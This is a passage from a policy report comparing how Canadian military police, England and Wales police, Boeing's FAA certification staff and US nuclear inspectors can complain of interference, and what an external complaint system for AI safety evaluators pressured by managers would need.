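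The Commission still had trouble obtaining documents. In one conduct case, about a police visit to a soldier who died by suicide, it asked for records in October 2024 and received them in July 2025, after the chairperson had called a hearing and issued a summons. In its annual report, published in June 2026, the Commission again asked for more powers, including the power to issue subpoenas in ordinary investigations and access to legally privileged information, according to JURIST's *Canada military police watchdog seeks greater authority to investigate complaints* (2026).

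Hanrahan is right that the Act does not expressly require her to answer reports on interference, and a court may have to decide how much disclosure the Act requires. But an investigator who complains gains little from the Commission's independence if the only officer who can change police practice is free to ignore its report.

### Instructions about a particular investigation

Under the written agreement of 1998, the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff could set general priorities for the Provost Marshal and receive information he needed for management decisions, but could not direct decisions in individual investigations. In 2013 Parliament amended the National Defence Act, and section 18.5(3) now allows the Vice Chief to issue written instructions or guidelines about a particular investigation.

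The Military Police Complaints Commission objected that this effectively cancelled the agreement, and it knew of no incident or study that had prompted the change. It did not expect the Vice Chief to use the power often, but it was concerned that the law now allowed an officer outside the police to give orders about a single case, which the reforms after Somalia had tried to prevent.

Parliament requires the Provost Marshal to make such an instruction available to the public, unless she considers that publishing all or part of it would not be in the best interests of the administration of justice. For example, an instruction to hold off arresting a suspect might have to stay secret until the arrest.

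The Vice Chief's instruction must be in writing, so a later examiner knows who gave it and what it required. The Provost Marshal, who receives the instruction, decides whether to withhold it, so the Vice Chief cannot keep it secret merely because it is embarrassing. This protection is limited because she reports to him and no outside body has to approve her decision to withhold.

Publication also lets a military police member on another team, a journalist or a victim's family read an instruction and question it, though none of them could bring an interference complaint. The investigator could still complain about the Vice Chief, who is an officer covered by section 250.19, but she would have to explain why an instruction that the Act allows was improper.

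### What Bill C-11 changes

Parliament has now voted to remove the Vice Chief's power. Bill C-11 received royal assent on 18 June 2026 as the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the National Defence Act and other Acts* (2026). It makes the head of the military police, renamed the Provost Marshal General, responsible to the defence minister. The minister may issue only general instructions or guidelines, in writing, and the Provost Marshal General must publish them. The new section has no exception for secrecy, though general instructions should rarely need to be secret.

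The Act also lets more people make interference complaints. How much this helps a colleague on another team depends on whether the change covers people who only saw or heard the interference, or just those with a stake in the case, such as victims.

In certain circumstances, the Act will require military police, and others who do police work under the Provost Marshal General's supervision, to make a complaint. Such a duty can protect the person who complains, since she can tell an angry superior that the law required it. It also means that an investigator who keeps quiet out of fear breaks the law.

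A drawback of the new reporting line is that the cabinet will be able to dismiss the Provost Marshal General without proving misconduct, because it will make the appointment "during pleasure" for up to four years. Since 2013 the law had set out a formal removal procedure. A minister who is not allowed to give orders about a case could still let it be known that the Provost Marshal General's job was at risk. Investigators could not bring an interference complaint about such a threat unless the revised complaint provisions cover the minister.

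The Department of National Defence's *Government of Canada Strengthens Military Justice System Through Royal Assent* (2026) traces these changes to a March 2024 bill that lapsed in January 2025, and to recommendations in an independent review of the National Defence Act. Only the two clauses that transfer sexual offences in Canada to the civilian authorities had a fixed starting date, 60 days after royal assent. The provisions on interference complaints and on the Provost Marshal General take effect only when the cabinet makes an order. Until then, section 250.19 and the Vice Chief's power continue unchanged.

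C-11 does not include the Commission's proposals to strengthen its own access to information, which it sent to ministers as a draft bill in 2024 and again in 2025. More people will be able to ask the Commission to investigate interference, but it will still have to hold a public hearing to force anyone to hand over evidence.

### England and Wales

Serving officers in England and Wales generally cannot use the public complaints system against their own force. Under the Police Reform Act 2002, an officer does not count as a member of the public if she served under the same chief constable as the person she accuses, or was on duty at the time. A detective whose superintendent orders her to stop investigating a suspect would therefore have to report the order another way, as would a colleague in the same force who overhears it. An off-duty officer from a different force who witnessed it could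 use the complaints system.

Whistleblower law offers the main alternative. Since 2004 the Employment Rights Act 1996 has protected police officers who report suspected crimes, breaches of legal duties, miscarriages of justice or dangers to health and safety, if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. They may report within their force or to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the national watchdog. If the force punishes them, they can bring a claim against it in an employment tribunal. The detective and the colleague who overheard the order have the same protection, because it does not depend on who was running the investigation. But neither has a right to a decision on whether the superintendent interfered.

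Since November 2018, organisations chosen by the Home Secretary have also been able to make super-complaints. The Home Secretary chose 16 organisations that year, most of them charities. A super-complaint must be about a feature of policing, in one or more forces, that appears to be significantly harming the interests of the public. The inspectorate of constabulary, the watchdog and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, examine it together and publish a report.

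One of them, the Centre for Women's Justice, complained in 2020 about how forces dealt with domestic abuse by their own officers. Some of the women whose experiences it described also worked for the police. In 2022, the three bodies found systemic weaknesses. An officer outside the affected team cannot make a super-complaint, but she can supply evidence for one without bringing a case in her own name. The law sets stricter conditions for protecting reports to a charity than for protecting reports to the watchdog. Also, one altered file would not amount to a pattern.

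Britain's military police have had their own Service Police Complaints Commissioner since June 2023. Soldiers and members of the public may complain about police conduct that affected them or that they witnessed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 849 Service Police Complaints* (2023). A complaint sent to the Commissioner goes to the police force concerned, except in exceptional circumstances. Members of that force cannot complain, nor can military police who were on duty at the time. They must raise concerns internally, and the force handles an allegation against a colleague as a conduct matter.

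The system covers complaints about service police, but not about commanders who put pressure on them. Since 2011, each head of service police has had a legal duty to try to keep investigations free from "improper interference", which includes any attempt by someone outside the service police to direct an investigation. But Parliament gave investigators no right to enforce that duty through a complaint. Members of the armed forces also fall outside the whistleblower provisions that protect civilian police, so a military investigator who is pressured, or a colleague who witnesses it, has less legal help than a civilian detective.

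## Aircraft makers' staff who certify safety for the regulator

Boeing employs more than 1,000 people who inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft. Like Canada's military police, they do public work under superiors who may want a different result. Since December 2020, federal law has barred supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with that work.

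### How the FAA delegates its work

Congress has let the federal government delegate aircraft certification since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule allowed whole organisations to apply for this authority. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, which a panel set up by Congress completed in February 2024, explains that an organization designation authorization (ODA) lets a company make certain findings and issue certificates for the FAA. The employees who do this belong to the company's ODA unit. Boeing received its first authorizations in 2009.

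A unit member might inspect a finished 737 before delivery. She can issue its airworthiness certificate if the aircraft meets the standards, but must refuse if she finds that bolts are missing. While she makes that decision, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, even though Boeing pays her and may give her other work the same afternoon.

FAA rules require the company to give unit members enough authority to do their delegated work, and to ensure that conflicting duties and other interference do not affect that work. Nuclear plants' quality-assurance staff need similar independence, but they do not act for the regulator.

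An employee can have conflicting duties even if nobody threatens him. A whistleblower report by the Senate Commerce Committee describes Mr Kucera, who ran conformity tests on engines for the FAA and also had to prepare General Electric engines to pass them. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". If he failed an engine, he would be recording a fault in his own preparation. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if she also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

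### Pressure during the certification of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months, and a whistleblower gave them a survey that Boeing had conducted among its ODA members in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. The committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says more than 520 members took part. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, add the figure on fear of reporting in a letter.

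| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Believed they had experienced undue pressure | 39% |
| Of those, had met it more than once | 80% |
| Understood how to report it | 97% |
| Worried about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |

If the first percentage applies to everyone who took part, about 200 people felt undue pressure, and about 160 of them had felt it more than once. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised the 97 per cent when he testified to Congress. But an employee can know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for doing so.

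The survey measured what people perceived, so it cannot show how many findings changed under pressure. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. In their comments, participants blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both FAA representative and company expert. Some of the pressure was probably ordinary management that left staff too little time, rather than an attempt to get a particular result. Boeing's chief engineer told the committee that the company trained managers in how to treat these staff, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it.

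House lawmakers wrote in July 2020 that problems with the ODA system "played key contributing roles" in both crashes, according to Claims Journal (2020). This judgement is about the whole system of delegation and does not mean that a manager made a particular unit member approve the fault that brought the aircraft down.

### What the 2020 law forbids

Congress responded with a package of reforms in December 2020. One of them is section 44742 of Title 49, set out in the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020). It defines interference as either of the following:

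- "blatant or egregious" words or conduct, for example threatening or berating a unit member, if a reasonable person would see in them an improper attempt to sway her work
- other duties or activities that conflict with the unit member's delegated work

The standard refers to a reasonable person, so the FAA does not have to prove what a manager was thinking. But "blatant or egregious" is a high threshold. A production manager who tells an inspector that she will lose her job unless she signs has plainly interfered. It is less clear whether a manager has interfered if he stops at her desk every morning to ask politely whether the aircraft is ready. Canada's military police can complain of any improper interference, even if it is not blatant.

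The second part of the definition covers arrangements like Kucera's, in which nobody behaved badly. It would be useful in AI companies, where a conflict of duties is easier to prove than a bad motive.

The ban applies only to supervisors at companies that make transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners. A supervisor who breaks it personally faces a civil penalty for each violation, whereas under California's SB 53 only the developer pays. The section leaves the FAA's other powers intact, so the agency can still act against a company that fails to keep its unit free from interference.

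Unit members must promptly report interference to an office that the company has designated. The office investigates and sends the FAA the report, its findings, any action the company took and any circumstances it considers mitigating. Boeing therefore examines the complaint first, but it cannot lawfully close the case without telling the FAA. SB 53 requires large AI developers to share internal reports with their own officers and directors, but does not require them to share those reports with the state.

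The procedure still gives a complainant less than Canada's does. Section 44742 lets the FAA decide when the company must report, and it does not require the agency to decide whether interference took place or to answer the unit member. She can, however, give the FAA her account directly, because another part of the 2020 reforms bars companies from forbidding unit members to communicate with the agency.

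### The penalties against Boeing

The FAA had acted against interference before Congress passed the ban. It sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on unit members. In August 2020 it proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on FAA designees or interfered with their work, and that Boeing had set up its ODA programme improperly (FAA 2020).

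Under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), Boeing paid $1,217,854. The FAA had also alleged that Boeing retaliated against a manager in the unit for filing a report of undue pressure, but it dropped that allegation after further reviewing whether it had enough evidence, which reduced the penalty by $33,333. Even a regulator with access to the company's staff and records may struggle to prove why an employer harmed someone. The FAA could still penalise the interference without establishing Boeing's motive.

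In the agreement, Boeing also accepted that the alleged violations would count as part of its record, which the FAA can use in future cases to justify heavier penalties or the suspension or revocation of a certificate. Both sides agreed that preventing interference was essential to Boeing's qualifications for keeping its delegated authority. Because Boeing had missed improvement targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority, the FAA at the same time collected $5.4 million in penalties that it had deferred under a 2015 agreement.

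The next case began when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. On 12 September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for the company's conduct from September 2023 to February 2024.

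According to FAA (2025), the agency found hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at a subcontractor's factory in Kansas. Boeing had also sought certificates for two aircraft that were not airworthy. A Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

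According to Michigan Public (2025), Boeing said at first that it was reviewing the proposal and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024. It paid the full fine in January 2026. The payment became public only on 2 September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters (*Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

This is the clearest recent case of a regulator punishing a company for pressure on someone who checks its safety. The unit member had recorded a finding, and the employee wanted the opposite finding to keep to the schedule, so there was little doubt about the motive. In the rerun test, the vice-president gave a similar order, but no regulator had set the standard the model had to meet.

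In its announcement, the FAA did not name the rule that the pressure broke, say how much of the fine was for it, or mention a penalty for the employee. If he was not a supervisor, the personal ban in section 44742 did not apply to him. An AI law that copied the section would have the same gap, since a product manager can put heavy pressure on an evaluator without supervising anyone.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of Boeing, called the fine inadequate because the company could absorb it as a cost of doing business. The eight months of silence about the payment further weakened the fine's effect, because other unit members could not learn that a complaint of pressure had ended with the company paying in full.

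### Whether staff trusted the reporting channels

The expert panel spent a year from March 2023 studying whether Boeing's safety arrangements worked. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. They spoke to Boeing employees at every level, from line workers to a board member.

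Interviewees, including unit members, doubted that the company's reporting systems would ensure open communication and protect people from retaliation. The panel does not say how many held this view, so their number cannot be compared with the 29 per cent who had worried about the consequences in 2016. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. If so, the panel heard less criticism than staff felt.

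In 2019 Boeing opened a confidential online portal called Speak Up, which it later promoted to unit members as a way to report undue pressure. In 2021 it separated ODA administration from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

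The panel also learned that the managers who decide an employee's pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports. A separate reporting line is of limited use to an inspector if her complaint can reach the person who sets her salary. Product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including 44 for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The 2025 fines cover a period within the panel's year of work, so an employee was pressing a unit member to approve a non-compliant 737 after Boeing had reorganised the unit and appointed the ombudsperson. One case does not show that the changes failed, since the unit member refused at first and the FAA found out.

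### What colleagues outside the unit can do

Section 44742 sets up a reporting procedure only for unit members. A mechanic outside the unit who overhears a supervisor threatening an inspector has no duty to report it. If he tells the company office, the section does not require the office to investigate or to inform the FAA. He can use Speak Up or write to the FAA himself, but neither gives him a right to a decision.

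Aircraft makers' employees who certify safety for the FAA are protected against retaliation. The general aviation whistleblower statute, section 42121 of Title 49, forbids employers to punish workers for giving the company or the federal government information about a suspected violation of FAA rules or other federal aviation safety law. It originally covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress extended it in 2020 to aircraft makers and their contractors and suppliers. The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would borrow the statute's complaint procedure for employees who suffer retaliation.

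The two statutes work better together than alone. Congress made interference by a supervisor unlawful, so a mechanic who reports the threat is reporting a violation of aviation safety law. He does not have to show that the aircraft was dangerous or that the inspector changed her finding. An outside employee at an AI developer who reports an order to weaken a test must identify another law that the order broke.

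If a similar pair of laws covered the rerun test, the evaluator and her team lead would have to report the vice-president's order to a company office, which would have to tell the regulator. The engineer and the contractor could report it with protection against retaliation, but could not trigger that procedure. The vice-president might escape a personal penalty because he gave the instruction calmly and threatened nobody. To cover him, legislators would have to leave out the words "blatant or egregious".

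Protection from retaliation does little for someone whose warning is not acted on, as happened to Edward Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory who was not in the ODA unit. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers under schedule pressure were bypassing procedures, and recommended halting production temporarily. It took him five weeks and another email to get a meeting. Boeing did not slow the line, and he retired early in August. After the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg.

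Pierson wanted someone to examine the factory. He had no retaliation to complain of, because nobody had dismissed him. House staff found no evidence that the problems he raised contributed to either crash, but concluded that senior leaders had not responded adequately to his warnings.

In Washington state, Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA run a confidential, non-punitive programme for safety reports. It comes closer to what Pierson needed, since the regulator takes part. The expert panel found that some Boeing sites lacked such a programme and recommended one at every site. A similar programme at an AI developer would let an engineer tell a regulator what he had seen without having to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

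### A certificate that the regulator can withhold

The FAA's greatest advantage over any regulator of AI is that Boeing needs its permission. Boeing must obtain a type certificate for each new design and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. An AI developer can release a model without approval from California's Attorney General or the EU's AI Office, which can act only afterwards, and only if the developer has broken the law.

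The certificate gives the unit member's refusal legal force. If an AI evaluator reports that a model has crossed a danger threshold, her company's executives can still decide to release it. A Boeing executive cannot overrule a unit member who will not sign. He has to fix the aircraft, persuade her that she is wrong or find a way to proceed without her signature. This gives him a strong reason to pressure her, so a law that gave AI evaluators the same authority would also need to ban interference.

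The FAA can also take back the work it has delegated. It withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and later for the 787. It returned the authority for both models only in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). After the door plug blew off, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025. Boeing had been building 52 a month in early 2019. One undelivered airliner is worth many times the $3.1 million fine, so these measures gave Boeing a much stronger reason to change.

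The FAA also has detailed standards that another inspector can use to check a unit member's finding, such as a missing bolt. AI evaluators mostly measure models against thresholds that their own companies wrote, and competent evaluators can disagree about how many attempts a test should allow. A regulator would have to settle some of these questions before it could tell whether a manager had corrected a poor test or suppressed a sound one.

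A regulator with the power to withhold a certificate can still use it badly. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and House staff blamed the aircraft's crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight" by an agency that had become too close to Boeing. The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, even as evidence grew that Boeing had not told it everything about the flight-control software involved.

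## Nuclear plant staff and independence from cost and schedule

Quality inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the companies that run the plants and, unlike Boeing's certification staff, do not act for the regulator. Federal rules require those companies to keep the people who check safety independent of cost and schedule. Anyone inside or outside a plant may bring a safety allegation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses the plants.

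### Whom the inspectors report to

Under Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, quality-assurance staff check, audit and inspect work that affects safety, to verify that others have done it correctly. They must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and confirm that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

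Suppose an inspector rejects a weld on a cooling pipe, and the repair would delay the reactor's restart by two days. If she works for the manager who has to restart the reactor on time, he can pressure her to accept the weld, or he can give the inspection to someone else. The company should have her report to someone who isn't responsible for the restart date, such as a head of quality with access to senior executives.

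The rule does not prescribe an organisation chart, and people can disagree about what counts as "sufficient". It also cannot remove the conflict entirely, because the chief executive is responsible for both the budget and safety. But under the rule, an executive who wants to accept the weld has to overrule the head of quality, which is harder to do quietly than pressuring an inspector.

OpenAI would struggle to meet this standard if it applied to AI developers, because its head of safety reports to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

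Appendix B gives this independence only to quality-assurance staff. Control-room operators also make safety decisions, and managers can pressure them too. The NRC learns of such pressure largely through inspections and allegations.

### How the NRC handles an allegation

An allegation is a claim, not yet shown to be true or false, of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the NRC regulates. The complainant does not have to belong to the affected team or identify a broken law. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 lists plant employees, contractors' employees, private citizens and anonymous sources among the sources of that year's allegations.

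An allegation normally goes through these steps:

1. NRC staff record it and divide it into separate concerns, usually between one and three.
2. A panel of NRC staff, called an allegation review board, decides how to examine each concern.
3. Inspectors may check the matter at the plant, or the NRC may ask the company to look into it and reply. Suspected deliberate violations can go to the NRC's Office of Investigations.
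4. The NRC decides whether the evidence supports each concern and writes to the complainant, if it knows who that is.
5. If the company broke a rule, the NRC considers a penalty or other enforcement.

When the NRC asks a company to investigate a complaint about itself, it saves its own staff work but could expose the complainant or alert the accused manager. It therefore tries not to ask when either is likely. It normally keeps a complainant's name from the employer, though an urgent safety problem or a court order may force it to release the name.

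The facts of a complaint can also identify the person who made it. The NRC publishes allegation figures for individual reactor sites but not for most smaller companies, where an employer could more easily guess who had complained. Complainants can also withhold their names from the NRC, but then the agency can't ask them questions. In 2024 someone anonymously alleged that staff at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to raise concerns, but the NRC could not evaluate the allegation because it lacked detail.

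Anonymity is of little use to someone who alleges retaliation, because investigators can't find out why a company demoted an engineer without asking about that engineer.

### The division of work with the Labor Department

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers, including plant operators and contractors, to punish workers for reporting suspected violations of nuclear law. It also protects workers who refuse to do something unlawful, provided they have told the employer why it is unlawful, according to the copy in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles these complaints. The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect such refusals.

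A worker who wants her job and lost pay back must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. The limit was 30 days before Congress amended the law in 1992. If the department has not made a final decision within a year, and the delay is not her fault, she can sue in federal court, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §5851*.

Under its employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC can fine a company for retaliation or suspend its licence, but it cannot give the worker her job back. The rule still allows employers to discipline someone who has reported a concern, as long as they have a legitimate reason (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Related NRC rules, such as 10 CFR 71.9 (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.71.9 Employee protection*), forbid employment agreements and settlements that discourage people from giving the agency information. OpenAI's whistleblowers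 complained of such terms in 2024.

Before the NRC investigates alleged retaliation, the complainant must provide facts that reasonably suggest four things:

- she raised a safety concern or did something else the law protects
- the employer then took action against her
- the people responsible knew what she had done
- what she had done was at least part of their reason

The NRC may then offer mediation. If she and the company settle, the NRC does not investigate. Otherwise she can ask for an investigation, which can take up to a year. An NRC panel then decides whether to act on the result. A settlement may give her money or a job sooner, but her colleagues may never learn whether the company retaliated.

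The agencies also use each other's findings. In 1996 the NRC proposed an $80,000 fine against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company. The Labor Department had concluded that TVA refused to hire a former nuclear inspector because he had a history of raising safety concerns. An appeals court reversed that conclusion, and the NRC withdrew the fine.

### A work environment in which staff will speak

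The NRC also examines whether staff are willing to report problems. It expects companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It calls an environment "chilled" if several people or groups believe their employer suppresses or discourages such concerns. The NRC can find that an environment is chilled without proving that anyone suffered retaliation. It may then ask the company to take corrective action in a "chilling effect letter".

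One warning sign is an unusual number of allegations from people who work at a site. NRC staff compare each plant's total with the median for operating sites, allowing for the size of its workforce. They normally look more closely at a two-reactor site if its total is more than three times the median. In 2024 the median was three, and Saint Lucie, a two-reactor plant in Florida, had 20 allegations, up from four the year before.

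NRC staff interviewed about 75 people in Saint Lucie's operations department. They concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. Twelve people interviewed in four other departments felt free to speak, although most hesitated to use the company's confidential concerns programme. Follow-up interviews in March 2025 revealed no new problems. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows that allegations about the plant from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025.

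A falling count could mean that staff trust their managers again or that they have given up on the regulator, and the NRC needs the interviews to tell which. Similar interviews at OpenAI could show whether its remaining safety staff are afraid to speak, but they would not establish why the company dismissed Tomek Korbak and his colleagues.

### Pressure on operators at Watts Bar

TVA runs the two-reactor Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. From 2012 to 2015, employees there raised 54 safety concerns with the NRC, the second most of any American plant, according to *Watts Bar Leads the Nation with Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016). TVA was also bound by a 2009 settlement of two retaliation cases, in which it promised to review proposed disciplinary and other adverse employment actions before taking them, and the NRC agreed not to fine it.

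On 11 November 2015, operators were heating up one of the reactors to restart it. The system that normally drains excess water from the reactor's cooling circuit was out of service. Staff at the centre that coordinated work during the shutdown wanted to continue anyway, and site managers knew this. The shift manager told the operators to proceed with a backup drain, though nobody had checked that it could drain enough water. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the circuit, rose out of control. The operators stopped the rise without following written procedures. Nobody was hurt, but the control room's log contained no account of what had happened.

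The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) says many operators reported that senior managers expected them to show that a planned operation was unsafe or prohibited before they could stop or delay it. The NRC blamed the site vice-president and plant manager at the time for a "pervasive weakness" in how the plant made decisions. It concluded that on the day of the restart the control room had "allowed production to override safety".

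Because managers expected operators to prove a danger before stopping, operators who were merely unsure had to carry on. This expectation could distort safety decisions even if no manager gave an improper order about a particular test or repair. Evaluators at an AI developer would be in the same position if they had to prove a model dangerous before anyone would postpone its release.

TVA argued that the plant's rule on cautious decision-making was "aspirational" and that the NRC could not enforce it. The NRC disagreed and cited TVA for breaking it. An AI developer accused of violating a vaguely worded safety framework could make the same argument.

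The NRC sent TVA a chilling effect letter in March 2016, long before it finished investigating the restart. It wrote that operators believed they could not use every available channel to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC intervened because of this fear even though it also wrote that it had found no serious safety violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017).

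The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan. TVA had to get people independent of the operations department to assess that department, look for the causes of the problem, and consider whether other departments shared it. TVA also had to evaluate how well it had kept its 2009 promises.

TVA accepted the NRC's conclusion in its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), and said its own investigators had reached a similar view after employees contacted its internal concerns programme in January. It told staff that control room staff had the final say over plant operations. It appointed a new site vice-president and moved the previous one to a planning role with the title of senior site vice-president. An executive from another TVA plant led the team that assessed Watts Bar, and a retired NRC official served on the team as an outside expert.

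The problem extended beyond one department. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of the industry, cites 2016 surveys in which only 36 per cent of maintenance workers felt free to report problems. But TVA's inspector general found that operators at the company's Sequoyah plant generally did feel free to report concerns.

TVA also found that it had not carried out all of its 2009 promises effectively. In June 2017 it reached another settlement with the NRC, covering all three of its nuclear plants and its corporate offices. Both sides agreed that a significant violation had occurred, but the NRC again imposed no fine because TVA had promised detailed improvements.

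### What happened to the fines

In August 2020 the NRC fined TVA $606,942 for retaliating against two former employees who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. It also banned a senior executive from NRC-licensed work for five years (NRC, 2020). TVA denied the violations and asked for a hearing.

In February 2021 the NRC's staff withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct, along with the related actions against the executive and another manager. On 3 November the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of judges within the NRC, ruled for TVA on three of the four violations and part of the fourth, without a full hearing. Five days later the staff cancelled the whole fine, as the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021) records.

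The NRC dealt separately with the 2015 restart, proposing penalties of $903,471 in November 2020. TVA disputed much of the case, and the NRC reduced the total to $303,471 in July 2021. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) maintains that all five violations occurred but that the agency no longer considers three of them wilful.

The remaining penalty was for incomplete and inaccurate information that the shift manager had given investigators, a violation TVA did not dispute. The penalty was the legal maximum for a one-day violation, but it did not punish TVA for the pressure on operators or their fear of speaking. Misleading an investigator is easier to prove because the investigator can compare the statement with other evidence.

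### Recent figures and criticism

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024. The evidence supported 26 per cent of reactor allegations in 2023 and 18 per cent in 2024. For other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories, the share fell from 56 to 39 per cent, though some of the 2024 cases were still open.

Retaliation was the most common category of reactor concern in 2024, but by 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of that year's retaliation complaints. Only 41 per cent of the reactor complaints had met the four-part test. The NRC had closed about a quarter of those, and in 83 per cent of the closed cases the complainant had withdrawn after receiving an offer of mediation or an investigation.

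The NRC notes that most complaints that warranted investigation were still being investigated or mediated, so the final number could be higher. It defends early mediation as a faster way to limit the damage a dispute does to the work environment, and says that about half of mediated cases have historically settled. It offered mediation 18 times in 2024. Eight of those offers led to an agreement to mediate, and by April 2025 only one case mediated in 2024 had settled.

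The figures do not show how many complaints were justified. Some workers probably mistook ordinary discipline for retaliation, while others may have withdrawn their complaints because they were exhausted or had found another job. At Saint Lucie, the NRC confirmed that operators worked in a chilled environment but did not substantiate any of the six retaliation complaints it received that year. Investigators can establish that people are afraid by interviewing dozens of them, but they need evidence of a manager's reasons to show that he punished someone for raising concerns.

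The process can also be slow. The NRC opened its formal investigation of the Watts Bar restart in August 2016 and finished it in May 2019. It settled on a final penalty in July 2021, more than five and a half years after the event. The NRC blamed TVA for unnecessary delays, citing the missing log entries and a lack of candour. Those delays explain part of the time, but the agency also took almost 18 months after its investigation ended to propose a penalty. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the agency was still evaluating some allegations from 2024 or earlier.

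### The rerun test under nuclear rules

If similar rules applied to AI developers, the evaluator and her lead could argue strongly that they should not report to the product vice-president or anyone else responsible for the launch date. If the vice-president had the authority to order them to rerun the test, that alone would be a problem for the company.

All four people could bring an allegation. The engineer could report the repeated job without belonging to the safety team or knowing either score, and the regulator could then ask for the records of both runs. The contractor could complain on the same terms, and the law would forbid his own firm from punishing him for it. The lead would be protected for refusing to hide the higher score, provided the order was unlawful and she had told the company so.

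The regulator would probably have its strongest case if the developer had submitted the 14 per cent result as a complete account of the test. The developer would then have given the regulator inaccurate information, as the Watts Bar shift manager did, and the regulator could penalise that without proving why the vice-president gave the order. But the regulator would not have to decide whether he had interfered with the evaluator's work, and the case might take years.

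## What an external complaint system for AI developers would need

Several proposals for protecting AI staff include parts of an external system for handling complaints about interference, although they were written mainly to deal with dangerous models and lawbreaking.

### Proposals so far

The Institute for Law & AI wants any federal whistleblower law for AI to include a formal reporting process, either a hotline or a government office that receives disclosures and perhaps responds to them. It bases this proposal on transport law, in which Congress often tells an agency to write rules for handling reports of security problems. The institute would give the job to an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI. It suggested whichever agency collected safety reports from developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

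An office like this could accept a report about the rerun test, but if it will only "perhaps" respond, the evaluator has no right to an answer. Ganz and Koch propose fixed deadlines for investigations, which would help her more.

On 14 October 2026, METR instead proposed that developers let outside assessors interview staff in private, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A private interview would let the team lead describe the vice-president's order without his knowing. But the assessors would have to decide to interview her, and she could not require them to pursue what she told them.

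The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter requested an anonymous reporting process, which is closer to a complaint system. To make it a process for interference complaints, a legislator would have to define interference and require a recipient outside the company to decide whether it had occurred.

### Why rules from other institutions need adapting

An AI evaluator has only an employment contract, and her employer writes most of the rules for her work. By contrast, a military police investigator holds a public office, Boeing's certification staff exercise FAA authority, and nuclear inspectors do work that federal rules require of every plant operator.

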